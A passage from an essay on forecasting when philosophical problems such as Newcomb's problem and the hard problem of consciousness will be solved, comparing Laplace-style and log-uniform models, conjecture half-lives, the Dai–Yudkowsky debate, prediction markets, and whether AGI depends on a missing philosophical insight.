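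Davidson rejects this plain count because it implies that, even after a thousand years of ever-growing effort had failed, the next year would have the same chance of success as this one. He prefers to count each 1 percent increase in total work as one trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 then counts the same as going from 10,000 to 10,100, which builds in diminishing returns. When a field grows steadily, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster-growing fields have more trials per year. He takes 4.3 percent as normal growth. At 3 percent, a year contains about 70 percent of the normal number of trials, and with *N* at 300 the chance of settling Newcomb's problem by 2046 is about 4 percent. The high figures from the plain count thus depend on assuming that extra work has no diminishing returns.

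### Problems that could be of any size

Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from difficulty instead of trials. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, he supposes that every problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that people solve it when the total resources they have spent on it reach *D*. For problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving a famous conjecture, nobody knows *D* even to within a factor of ten.

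He suggests using a log-uniform prior, which treats all orders of magnitude within a plausible range as equally likely. A difficulty between 10 and 100 units of work is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000, if both intervals lie in the range. If *x* is the least work that could be enough and *y* is the most that could be necessary, the chance of success by the time people have done *z* units of work is ln(*z*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*). Each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to this chance.

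If people have spent *z* without success, *D* must be greater than *z*, so they can discard the part of the range below *z* and spread their belief over the rest. The chance of success by the time the total reaches *z′* is then ln(*z′*/*z*)/ln(*y*/*z*).

Suppose the work required could be up to 1,000 times what philosophers have done so far, and total work again grows by 3 percent a year. The chance of a solution by 2046 is then 0.6/ln(1,000), or about 9 percent. If the maximum were 100 times the work so far, the chance would be 13 percent, and if it were a million times, 4 percent. The maximum is a guess, but raising it from 100 to a million reduces the chance only by a factor of three.

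The model becomes implausible near the ceiling. At 3 percent growth, total work reaches 1,000 times its present level in about 230 years, so taking the ceiling literally means being certain of a solution by the 2250s. The hazard rate would rise from 0.4 percent a year today towards certainty, even though two more centuries of failure ought to make people less hopeful. Cotton-Barratt recommends the flat shape only as a local approximation to a smoother curve, and it seems adequate for a period as short as twenty years.

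The simple formulas here also ignore that people can be lucky or unlucky in how they attack a problem, and that they may be able to see that a solution isn't close. Cotton-Barratt's example is fusion, where spending an extra $100 today has practically no chance of finishing the job. People can also change their approach as they learn how hard a problem is. The formulas leave this out, but *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models how uncertainty about difficulty affects problem-solving strategies.

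### Why the answers differ

The table shows the chance of settling each problem by 2046. The rows based on the amount of work use the assumption that total work on each problem grows by 3 percent a year.

| Method | What makes an act right | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting years | 0.8% | 26% |
| Davidson's version, counting years, *N* = 300 | 0.7% | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, counting work | 45% | 45% |
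| Log-uniform prior, counting years, ceiling 1,000 times | 0.1% | 4% |
| Log-uniform prior, counting work, ceiling 1,000 times | 9% | 9% |

Much of the spread comes from how much the next twenty years add to the time or work already spent on a problem. By 2046, those twenty years will make up 0.8 percent of all the years people have spent on the question of right action, but 45 percent of all the work if work grows as assumed. For Newcomb's problem, the shares are 26 and 45 percent, so the choice between counting years and counting work matters less.

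The rest comes from how much a doubling of effort should help. Under Laplace's rule, a long-unsolved problem has about a 50 percent chance of being solved before total effort doubles. With the log-uniform prior and a ceiling of 1,000 times, the chance is only 10 percent for the next doubling. The 45 percent figure therefore requires the generous assumptions that effort will nearly double in twenty years and that doubling it gives an even chance of success.

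Figures on the growth of the profession would help in deciding whether to count years or work. They would need to go far back, since the result was 45 percent assuming steady growth and 16 percent assuming a late start. The number of philosophers would not be enough, because the calculation depends on work on the particular problem. The profession could double in size while the number of people working on Newcomb's problem stayed the same.

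Even good figures would not show whether more work brings faster results. If it does, problems should have been solved faster in periods and fields with more people working on them. The two PhilPapers surveys offer a weak test. Growth of 3 percent a year would have added almost 40 percent to total work between 2009 and 2020, but agreement on the big questions hardly changed. It also matters whether philosophers are making separate attempts, since fifty papers that repeat one argument with small changes are closer to one attempt than to fifty.

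Some of the things a solution might depend on take time however many people work on the problem. For example, if agreement spreads as younger philosophers replace older ones, its pace depends on how long careers last. If a problem needs a discovery from another science, the date of its solution depends on progress in that science. A forecast based on the number of years is therefore better suited to predicting when philosophers will agree than when someone will first have a good answer, which may depend mainly on how many capable people look for one.

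For the ancient question, 0.8 percent is probably too low, because the calculation gives a year in ancient Athens the same weight as a year with thousands of professional philosophers. An estimate of 45 percent is hard to believe, given how little agreement a century of professional philosophy has produced. The 9 percent in between looks more reasonable, but its growth rate and ceiling aren't based on data about philosophy.

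### How long mathematical conjectures last

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post on the forum LessWrong doubted his starting assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and asked about evidence from problems already solved. The closest thing to such evidence comes from mathematics. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020, and Bergal reports the results in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

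The researchers estimated the share of conjectures still open at each age after they were posed. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. It includes unresolved cases by counting a conjecture still open after 80 years as having lasted at least 80. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. The hazard rate, which is the yearly chance that an open conjecture is resolved, is constant at about 1 in 170. An open conjecture therefore has about an 11 percent chance of being resolved in any twenty years, however long it has been open.

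Hilbert's 23 problems provide a rough check on this half-life. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians should have resolved about 11 of them between 1900 and 2014, and by Chalmers's count they had clearly solved around ten. Someone who used Laplace's rule in 1900 would have expected them to solve almost all 23. The comparison therefore supports Davidson's complaint about Laplace's rule, though some of Hilbert's problems are probably on the Wikipedia list, so the two sets of evidence are not independent. The conjecture data also count against the plain work clock, because a hazard rate of 3 percent a year would mean a half-life of 23 years instead of 117.

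The list includes only conjectures that people remember, which could make the estimated half-life too long or too short. As Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, while the hardest conjectures may be famous because they have gone unsolved for so long. Davidson used the 1 in 170 figure for one of his four reference classes for AGI. He thought this class had the best data of the four but was the least informative, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

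Philosophy resembles mathematics more closely than engineering does, because people work on both mostly by thinking. But mathematicians can check an answer, and philosophers usually can't. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Levent Alpöge had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the help of an AI model. The conjecture implies that if a certain quantity calculated from a polynomial map has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map can't send two different points to the same place. In Alpöge's example, the value is −2 everywhere but three different points go to the same place, which anyone can check by redoing the calculation.

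A conjecture is also a precise statement that a proof or a counterexample will resolve. Many philosophical questions have no agreed formulation, so part of the work is to find out what the question is. Some have also been open for 2,400 years. If philosophical questions had a half-life of 117 years, the chance of a given one staying open that long would be about one in 1.5 million. They have lasted partly because there were few philosophers for most of that time, but the problems in Russell's 1912 book have also outlasted a century of professional work. The 11 percent from mathematics is therefore probably too high for the big questions.

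The mathematical rate may be out of date. The conjecture list stops in 2020, so its half-life comes from a period when people did nearly all the work. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that many mathematicians regard recent results by AI models, including solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, as a phase transition in what the models can do.

### When there may be no answer

All the calculations so far assume that a solution exists and that people would find it with enough time or work. Cotton-Barratt warns that some problems will turn out to be impossible. A philosophical question might have no right answer, or one that human minds can't reach. Both possibilities affect a forecast in the same way, because in either case people will never solve the question.

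The first step in correcting for this is to multiply *P*, the chance of success by 2046 assuming there is an answer people can find, by (1 − *u*), where *u* is the probability that there isn't one. Someone who thinks such an answer is as likely to exist as not would halve every figure in the table, so the 45 percent becomes 23 and the 9 percent becomes a little over 4.

Failure should then raise *u*, because failure is certain if there is no answer and less than certain if there is one. After a further period without success, the new value of *u* is *u*/(1 − (1 − *u*) × *P*). The increase is larger when success had seemed more likely. Starting from 50 percent today, another twenty years of failure would raise *u* to 65 percent if *P* for that period was 45 percent, and to 52 percent if it was 9 percent. On the calendar version of Laplace's rule, twenty more years of failure would hardly change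 *u* for a question that has already been open for 2,400 years.

The failures so far should have had the same effect. Suppose that when philosophers first took up a problem, there was a 10 percent chance that it had no answer they could find. In Davidson's version with *N* at 300, 57 years of failure on Newcomb's problem raise that chance only to 12 percent, while 2,400 years of failure on the question of what makes an act right raise it to 50 percent. If the number of philosophers was constant until 1926, those 2,400 years amount to only 146 at today's pace, and the figure is 14 percent. The chance that an ancient question has no findable answer therefore depends heavily on how much effort people have put into it.

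With Laplace's original rule, the same 10 percent chance that the problem is impossible would have risen to 87 percent for Newcomb's problem after only 57 years. Davidson found a similar effect with AGI. When he began with a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible, a first-trial probability of 1/300 raised that chance to 23 percent by 2020, and a first-trial probability of 1/10 raised it to 67 percent. He took such large changes as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. People who expect quick success will conclude too soon, when it doesn't come, that success is impossible.

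A proof that a problem has no answer could settle it. Mathematicians count a conjecture as resolved when someone shows that it is false, and philosophers might agree that "one box or two?" has no single right answer because it mixes two different ideas of rational choice. If that counts as a solution, the correction for unanswerable questions should be smaller, since some of the probability in *u* covers questions that philosophers could still settle.

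## What estimates have been offered, and what do they rest on?

Very few people have publicly given a probability that a philosophical problem will be solved by a particular date. More often, people say that a problem is very hard or will take a long time, or they bet on a related scientific question. These remarks and bets can still help a forecaster if it is clear what the person means by "solved" and what their reasons are.

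### Dai and Yudkowsky in 2013

The most detailed dispute about how to make such an estimate took place on LessWrong in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that hoped to design a "Friendly AI", an AI much cleverer than people that would reliably act well. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai pointed out that any such design would include many philosophical assumptions, and that some of them might then govern the world permanently. Philosophers have agreed on a final answer to virtually no significant problem, so Dai thought a small team very unlikely to answer a whole range of them correctly.

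Carl Shulman suggested that a careful team would demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Dai replied that one could already predict from the history of philosophy that the team would not meet those standards, so he didn't see the point of aiming for them.

Dai was applying Yudkowsky's rule that the outside view works better than the inside view when problems have similar causes, people tend to be too optimistic about them, and unforeseen troubles are common. Dai also quoted advice to combine several reference classes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and asked readers which classes to use. One reader proposed problems that were once part of philosophy but no longer are. Dai objected that those were the problems with checkable answers, and the reader replied that nobody can generally tell in advance which problems will turn out to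 be easy.

The estimate depends a good deal on the weights. Suppose a forecaster expects that in twenty years philosophers will settle 1 percent of old philosophical questions and mathematicians will settle 11 percent of open conjectures. If the figure for philosophy gets three times as much weight as the figure for mathematics, the estimate for a new problem is 3.5 percent. With equal weights, it is 6 percent.

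Yudkowsky preferred the inside view. He argued that "hard" philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting a protein's shape is, and that the real answers should fit on a page once people have cleared away the confusion. Dai replied with an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP (roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), which has a yes-or-no answer that is extremely hard to find. Dai also doubted that one page would be enough if it had to include the justification. Without anything like a proof, people can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in it or a better alternative.

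Dai seems right that a short answer can still be hard to find. But if the answers are short, one person with the right idea might find one without a large research programme, so a sudden solution is more plausible than the slow change in survey results suggests. This is a reason to be less certain about when a solution will come, but only a weak reason to expect one soon.

Dai and Yudkowsky had discussed a related estimate in 2012, when Dai asked how likely it was that a single procedure could solve all philosophical problems. "Very low, of course," Yudkowsky answered, but he added that a single procedure had turned out to work for all empirical problems. Dai then asked whether one could forecast future confusion by comparing how fast people clear up problems with how fast new ones appear. He thought each step forward was revealing more problems, in which case this method gives no finishing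 date. Yudkowsky thought that problems always look more complicated than their solutions, so a long list of confusions doesn't show that people need an equally long list of new ideas.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

Yudkowsky also denied that the philosophers' record applied to him. He said that philosophers who can't agree on free will seemed like "entirely different sorts of creatures", with ways of thinking he would never consider trying. He named only Gary Drescher as relevant, who he thought had solved free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky would have been nervous about a problem he planned to work on if Drescher had then spent decades failing at it.

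Yudkowsky accepted the outside view in principle, but the only member of his reference class was Drescher. Dai asked why the class should not include the people who first came up with utilitarianism or Bayesian decision theory, who had missed problems that others later found in their ideas. Drescher was also less sure than Yudkowsky, since Dai reported that Drescher was still looking for alternatives to an account of decisions that Dai thought the answer about free will depends on.

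Many philosophers have believed that they had a new method, so someone who makes this claim needs evidence that the method works, even though past failures tell us less about a new method than about the old ones. Yudkowsky's best evidence would have been problems he had already solved, but readers disagreed about whether he had solved them. According to Dai, Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved metaethics, but Dai found the solution totally unsatisfying and had written several posts explaining why. Another reader thought that some major issues were resolved but that important confusions remained about free will and truth.

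Dai worried more that MIRI would solve the problems incorrectly and believe it had succeeded than that it would fail to solve them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of finding the right answer to a problem, and would feel sure of a right answer 90 percent of the time and of a wrong answer 50 percent of the time. When the team feels sure, the chance that it is right is 9/(9 + 45), or about 17 percent. If it felt sure of a wrong answer only 1 percent of the time, as might happen where people can check a proof, the chance would be 91 percent. An inside view therefore deserves much less trust in a field where mistakes are hard to notice.

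MIRI's supporters sometimes said it had a "medium probability" of success overall. In *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a reader asked what this estimate rested on and how they defined success. One supporter put the probability at about 10 percent. These estimates concern Friendly AI as a whole, but if Friendly AI requires solving certain philosophical problems, anyone who gives MIRI a 10 percent chance must give at least a 10 percent chance that someone will solve those problems in time. Paul Christiano, another participant in the 2013 discussion, doubted that Friendly AI requires solving them.

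### Several decades for metaphilosophy

In a later discussion with the philosopher William MacAskill about the risks of advanced AI, Dai wrote that solving metaphilosophy, in the sense of having a method, may take at least multiple decades. He based this estimate on comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, and gave no probability.

The comparison seems to support a longer period than Dai's "at least multiple decades", so his estimate is best read as a minimum. Philosophers have not solved metaethics or the philosophy of mathematics, so neither field can be used to measure how long a solution takes. Modern metaethics is often dated from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* of 1903. On Davidson's version of Laplace's rule, with *N* at 300, the 123 years since then would leave about a 7 percent chance of solving metaethics in the next thirty. Dai himself has said that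 metaethics has defied solution for centuries.

Fewer people may also have tried to solve metaphilosophy than metaethics. Dai has complained that philosophers show little interest in it. Academic philosophers told him that it is a flourishing subfield, and that many of their colleagues turn to questions of method as they gain experience. Dai replied that he meant something more general, a unified account of all philosophical reasoning, including reasoning in metaethics and in metaphilosophy itself. If few people have attempted this, the lack of results is weak evidence about what a serious effort could achieve. But an account that has to cover metaethics and the rest of philosophy could easily be harder than metaethics alone.

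His estimate may also allow for people becoming more intelligent. He hopes that humanity will pause AI development and use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that each new generation might solve problems much faster. If that happened, the speed of philosophy in the twentieth century would be a poor guide to its future speed.

### What the length of a long reflection implies

MacAskill and Toby Ord are the best-known advocates of a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what it ought to do before taking irreversible steps. Ord has suggested that this might be worth spending centuries or more on, and other philosophers have mentioned tens of thousands of years. Anyone who proposes such a length is implicitly estimating how fast philosophy progresses, since they would have little reason to set aside a thousand years if they expected people to answer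 the important questions within fifty.

But philosophy could take a long time to solve even if progress on each question weren't very slow. Suppose philosophical questions had the same half-life as mathematical conjectures, 117 years. The chance that a particular question was still open after a thousand years would be about 0.3 percent. With a hundred independent questions, the chance that at least one was still open would be nearly one in four.

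The proposed lengths also depend on the stakes. If humanity is about to make an irreversible decision, even a small chance of catching a mistake might justify waiting for centuries. Someone could think people would probably have the right answers after a hundred years and still want another nine hundred to make sure. The proposed lengths show how long their authors think it would be worth waiting, which could be much longer than they expect the philosophy to take.

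Joe Carlsmith recommends something similar but doesn't say how long it would take. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested leaving these questions to our descendants, who could take as long as they need and would, he hopes, be far more intelligent and better informed. He seems to expect better thinkers as well as more time, so his view is hard to turn into an estimate for philosophers as they are now.

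### The bet about consciousness

One well-known forecast about a problem close to philosophy has passed its deadline. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness by 2023, according to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*. Nautilus later reported that Koch believed 25 years was more than enough time.

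The bet had largely been forgotten until the journalist Per Snaprud found a recording of his 1998 interview with Chalmers. According to The Debrief, the tape reminded Koch and Chalmers of the terms. In Snaprud's account, which C C (2023) reposted, Koch proposed the bet after a few drinks in a smoky bar in Bremen.

Koch conceded the bet in June 2023 at a conference in New York, where researchers had just presented a test of two leading theories of consciousness. One theory predicted that networks of neurons at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony for a sustained period, but the researchers did not observe this. A prediction of the rival theory also failed. Koch and Chalmers used these inconclusive results to settle the bet, according to Scientific American. Koch bought the wine, then offered to go double or nothing on someone finding a brain marker of consciousness by 2048. Chalmers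 accepted at once, Upworthy reported.

Koch would have won the bet if scientists had found a neural pattern that always accompanies experience, even if nobody could explain the connection, so the bet did not require solving the hard problem. The journal *Nature*, quoted in Murphy's *Consciousness*, described the bet as being about the mechanism by which neurons produce consciousness, which is much more demanding. Under the easier description, the result is worse news for optimists, because scientists failed to find something well short of a full solution.

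One lost bet is limited evidence. Someone who thought in 1998 that Koch's chance was equally likely to be 80 percent or 20 percent should, after his loss, be 80 percent confident in the lower figure. If the chance is the same in each 25-year period, they should give Koch a 32 percent chance of success by 2048. The science journalist John Horgan expects consciousness to be even more baffling by then.

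In remarks that Murphy quotes, Chalmers says consciousness has gradually been changing from a very big philosophical mystery into one that people can get at least a partial grip on scientifically. Scientific American's *David Chalmers Thinks the Hard Problem Is Really Hard* reports that he believes science can solve consciousness but doesn't think a final theory is close. A philosopher at New York University, writing for Edge, also expects conceptual advances connected with neuroscience to solve the hard problem, probably through ideas that nobody can now anticipate, but neither philosopher gives a date.

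Chalmers has, however, given probabilities for the possible answers:

- 10 percent for illusionism, on which conscious experience as people conceive of it is an illusion
- 30 percent for panpsychism, on which something like mind is present throughout the physical world
- 30 percent for dualism, on which the mind is something over and above the physical
- 30 percent for something else

The first three views all have defenders, so on these figures there is a 70 percent chance that some philosophers already believe roughly the right kind of theory, though no camp has more than a 30 percent chance of being roughly right.

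### Questions on forecasting sites

On Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, a few questions come closer to a number with a date. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, most of which assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. In one of them, will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, asks about the ability of AI to do philosophy well. An earlier question by will_aldred (2023) is about Chalmers's own opinion. These were the forecasts in November 2025:

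| Question | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved? | 11% | 44 |
| Five years after AGI, will a long reflection be underway? | 5% | 31 |
| Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030? | 57% | 19 |
| Will the philosopher Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030? | 61% | 28 |

The 11 percent is the closest of these to an estimate for solving philosophy. It concerns a means of answering philosophical questions, so the Metaculus question could resolve "yes" while every philosophical question remained open. Metaculus scheduled it to resolve on 1 January 2036, which would require AGI by about the start of 2031. Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by then, or that humanity will survive it, should give a lower figure for competent AI philosophers by 2036. The 11 percent is compatible with Bentham's Bulldog's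 60 percent for AI finding the right moral answers, which has no deadline.

A few dozen forecasters is a small group, and they get no feedback on such questions for years. In *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, a Metaculus staff member announced the series and asked people to post comments because forecasters have less of a track record over such long periods. The staff member also advised looking at how forecasters reason about some long-term questions before giving their predictions much weight.

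The questions about Chalmers and Long are easier to resolve, since someone can ask the two men what they believe. But either could come to believe in conscious AI and be wrong, or be right and fail to convince other philosophers.

Metaculus users have made at least one forecast about philosophers' opinions that we can check. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked them to predict the survey result on whether future AI systems will be conscious. The 59 forecasters together predicted 52.7 percent, but the result was 39.19 percent, a miss of more than 13 points on a survey less than a year away. This is only one case, and they had no earlier figure to start from because the 2009 survey had not included the question.

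Manifold, a prediction site where people trade with play money, has a market called *If the hard problem of consciousness is solved*, where users bet on what will then turn out to be true. Its creator will decide the outcome by personal judgment, but only if there is scientific consensus that someone has solved the problem. One possible outcome is a formal proof that the problem is unsolvable, so such a proof would count as a solution. The market doesn't give a probability that the problem will be solved. One user asked for a separate market on when it would be.

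Another Manifold question, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, had a deadline and a precise test. Its creator planned to recruit three judges with some training in philosophy. Each would rank four ideas, one from an AI and three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would succeed if at least two judges ranked its idea above last place. If its ideas were as impressive as the others and the rankings were random, it would have about an 84 percent chance of success. The test is precise because it measures only how impressed the judges are, and they could be impressed by a false idea.

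## Does building advanced AI wait on a philosophical breakthrough?

Some people expect a long wait for AGI because they think its builders lack an essential idea. David Deutsch thinks the missing idea is philosophical. He argued for this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. A weaker view is that builders lack several ideas about intelligence, which could come from philosophy, mathematics or tinkering with programs. On either view, forecasting AGI requires forecasting when someone will have the missing ideas.

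### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. The brain is a physical object, so some program could do everything a brain does.
2. What sets people apart from apes, and from every existing program, is that they create new explanations. They do it by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
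3. Nobody knows how people create explanations, so nobody can write a program that does the same.
4. What they lack is philosophy, not computer science or neuroscience. Most researchers assume that a mind turns experience, rewards and punishments into ideas. Deutsch believes the philosopher Karl Popper showed this to be wrong, and that without Popper's theory of knowledge they can't even guess what the program would have to do.
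5. Once they understand this, writing the program should not be very difficult.

The claim that AGI is possible is the safest part of the argument. Some people have suggested that the brain depends on quantum computation or undiscovered physics, and that this is why ordinary computers have failed to match it. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, finds this implausible and says most researchers in his field agree.

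Deutsch defines AGI more strictly than most forecasters do. A program that lacks even one cognitive ability characteristic of people doesn't qualify. Scott Alexander's milestone is an AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Such an AI might never come up with an original explanation. It could arrive in the next few years and change the world a great deal even if Deutsch is right about what he calls AGI.

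He argues from genetics that the programming will be easy. Humans can create explanations and, he believes, apes can't, so the instructions for doing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that only one idea is missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had. But a short answer can be very hard to find, as Wei Dai pointed out to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The differences in DNA also build on an ape's brain, which can already see, remember and learn. Programmers who start without such a brain might need to supply much more than those differences.

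Deutsch thinks building AGI requires much of the same philosophy as living with it, so he isn't worried that AGI will arrive before people have that philosophy.

### Building without understanding

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people can't build what they don't understand. In his book, Deutsch offers a test for theories of the mind: "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it." The test seems reasonable, but his argument depends on the converse, that if you haven't understood it, you can't program it.

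Evolution produced people, who can create explanations, without being guided by a theory of knowledge. This proves that understanding isn't strictly necessary, but building AGI without it could take far more computation. Ajeya Cotra's well-known "biological anchors" report estimates how much computation it would take to train AGI by comparing the task with natural processes. According to Epoch AI, whose review of AI forecasts uses data up to late 2022, her estimates run from about 10^24 calculations, based on what a brain does in one human lifetime, to 10^52, based on the whole of evolution. If engineers had to repeat evolution, they could need 10^28 times as much computation as if they only had to reproduce one lifetime of learning, and understanding might then be the only practical route.

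Machine learning is a more practical counterexample. To train a large language model, engineers adjust billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting text, then adjust them further by rewarding good answers. Nobody designs most of the resulting abilities or can fully explain them. This is very close to the approach that Deutsch compared in 2012 to curing infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours.

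At an event in Berlin in September 2025, he said he used to think that no computer could hold an open-ended conversation without being an AGI, and that ChatGPT had proved him wrong. He still didn't think ChatGPT was an AGI. He can reasonably conclude that conversation requires less than he had thought. But an ability he thought required the breakthrough arrived without it, and the same could happen with creating explanations.

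In a 2012 reply to Deutsch, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, blamed the field's slow progress on weak hardware, scarce funding, and the difficulty of getting many separate components to work together. AI has improved enormously since then, alongside huge increases in hardware and funding and without any agreement on Popper. This fits Goertzel's account much better than Deutsch's, although Goertzel expected a system assembled from many different parts, and a language model is mostly one large network.

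### Many ideas instead of one

Someone who rejects Deutsch's argument might still think that present methods lack something important. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, makes this case in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He expects people to make the first AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. Earlier ideas of this kind include search and gradient descent, which improves a program through many small steps that each reduce its errors. He thinks these ideas come largely from a few exceptional thinkers, whom he calls natural philosophers, and that people can reach many of the ideas only after finding others. He also thinks, though not very strongly, that people don't yet have enough of these ideas.

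His view conflicts with one of the main arguments for short timelines, which he takes from an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, but companies are increasing the amount they use much faster than in most of AI's history. They are therefore moving quickly through the range of amounts that might be enough, so the chance of AGI in each year is unusually high. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty uses the same reasoning. Effort that doubled every year would cover a thousandfold range in ten years, compared with about 230 years at 3 percent growth.

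Benson-Tilsen accepts the reasoning only if everything AGI needs is growing at that speed, and he doesn't think original thought about intelligence is. There are many more AI researchers than before, but they tend to think alike, and many are scaling up, applying and varying existing ideas. Adding researchers also does little to speed up discoveries that have to come one after another.

He is less precise about language models. He thinks their concepts are mostly "in the data", meaning that a model can combine the concepts it has absorbed from human writing, but doesn't reshape them to fit new situations as people do. A person who can talk sensibly about an advanced mathematical idea can usually recognise it in an unfamiliar setting, or change one of its properties and see what follows. He argues that people wrongly assume a language model can do this too when it produces the same sentences.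 When a model does something impressive, they should conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected, but also that the task required less intelligence than they thought.

Some of these claims were easier to defend in 2023, when the post was written. Developers have since trained models to work through problems at length before answering. But Benson-Tilsen expected models to keep gaining abilities, especially on short tasks with clear scoring, so further gains of this kind don't refute him.

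People have raised several objections:

- Daniel Kokotajlo points out that animal breeders get good results without understanding how animals work inside. Benson-Tilsen replies that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined, and AI developers have no such stock to choose from. He would expect AGI sooner if they could experiment with detailed copies of human brains.
- With so many people trying, someone will presumably supply whatever is missing. He largely agrees, but this is a reason to think people will find the ideas, and it gives no reason to think they already have them or will have them soon.
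- Researchers can also make progress by trying things. One reader argued that language models gave them many new parts to experiment with, and that they don't need a deep theory until the easy experiments run out.
- Even if people seldom use brand-new concepts, skilled use of existing ones could be enough to run a company, do most research or improve an AI. Another reader gave this as his reason for no longer seeing the weakness as a serious obstacle.

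The last objection seems to me the strongest in practice, but it shifts the question somewhat, from when AI will be able to do what people do to when AI will matter. Benson-Tilsen himself would not be surprised if AI eliminated millions of jobs within ten years.

He gave a 3 to 10 percent chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, a further 40 to 45 percent over the following 45 years, and a median of about 2075. He called these rough guesses and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. In later replies to readers, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at around 20 percent and said his views had changed little. He clarified that he had meant to assume no pause in research. He also thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, partly because he expected people to return to the missing ideas once they had exhausted present methods.

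### Turning insights into a date

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an interactive model that estimates the date of AGI by counting insights, which are advances in understanding that improve what a system can do without using more resources. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the model's main assumption is that AI progresses by accumulating these insights. The group compiled a list of major insights in the history of AI, reaching back to Han-dynasty China. Users guess what share of the necessary insights has already been found, and the model calculates when the rest will be found.

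According to Epoch AI, the model bases its rate of discovery on insights since 1945 that are at least as significant as long short-term memory, a neural network design from the 1990s for handling sequences such as text. It assumes that this rate stays constant.

Suppose, in round numbers, that researchers have found 80 insights in about 80 years, or one a year. If these are a fraction *f* of the total required, 80 × (1/*f* − 1) are still missing. The table gives the resulting dates, counting from 2026 at one insight a year. The last column instead assumes that the number found each year grows by 5 percent a year.

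| Share already found | Insights missing | AGI at one insight a year | AGI with 5% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 80% | 20 | 2046 | 2040 |
| 50% | 80 | 2106 | 2059 |
| 20% | 320 | 2346 | 2084 |

If one person thinks researchers have 95 percent of the insights needed for AGI and another thinks they have half, their predicted dates will be 76 years apart at a constant rate of discovery, even if they agree about the history. Nobody can count the missing insights without knowing how to build AGI, so the historical data do little to settle the date.

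A forecaster can spread belief over many possible totals instead of choosing one share. One standard way is to use a Pareto distribution, which allows for the total being far larger than the number of insights found so far. If people have found *n* insights today and will have found *m* by some later date, the chance that *m* is enough is 1 − (*n*/*m*)^α. A smaller α gives more weight to very large totals. With 80 insights today and 100 by 2046, the chance of AGI by then is 20 percent if α is 1, the same as Laplace's rule gives when applied to insights instead of years. If α is a quarter, the chance is 5 percent.

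The Median Group's model is closer to the second case. According to Epoch AI's summary, it gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Epoch's staff didn't find it persuasive, and gave it an average weight of 3 percent among five such models, compared with 50 percent for Cotra's.

Epoch questions the constant rate in particular. Discoveries could slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as more people and money enter the field. The method also treats all insights above a certain importance as equal, when one idea might replace twenty lesser ones. It assumes the number of insights required is fixed, although more computing power might let engineers manage with fewer. I would use the model to check whether someone's predicted date is consistent with their view of what is missing, but I would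 not take its median seriously.

### If the next paradigm is near

Scott Alexander uses the history of AI in nearly the opposite way. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI and that researchers need a new paradigm (a different basic approach), then asks how different it would have to be.

He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is a neural network. It will probably also use deep learning, which means training networks with many layers and which he dates to 2010. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong in 2017 with the transformer, the network design behind language models. The missing advance might therefore be about as large as the transformer, or at most about as large as deep learning.

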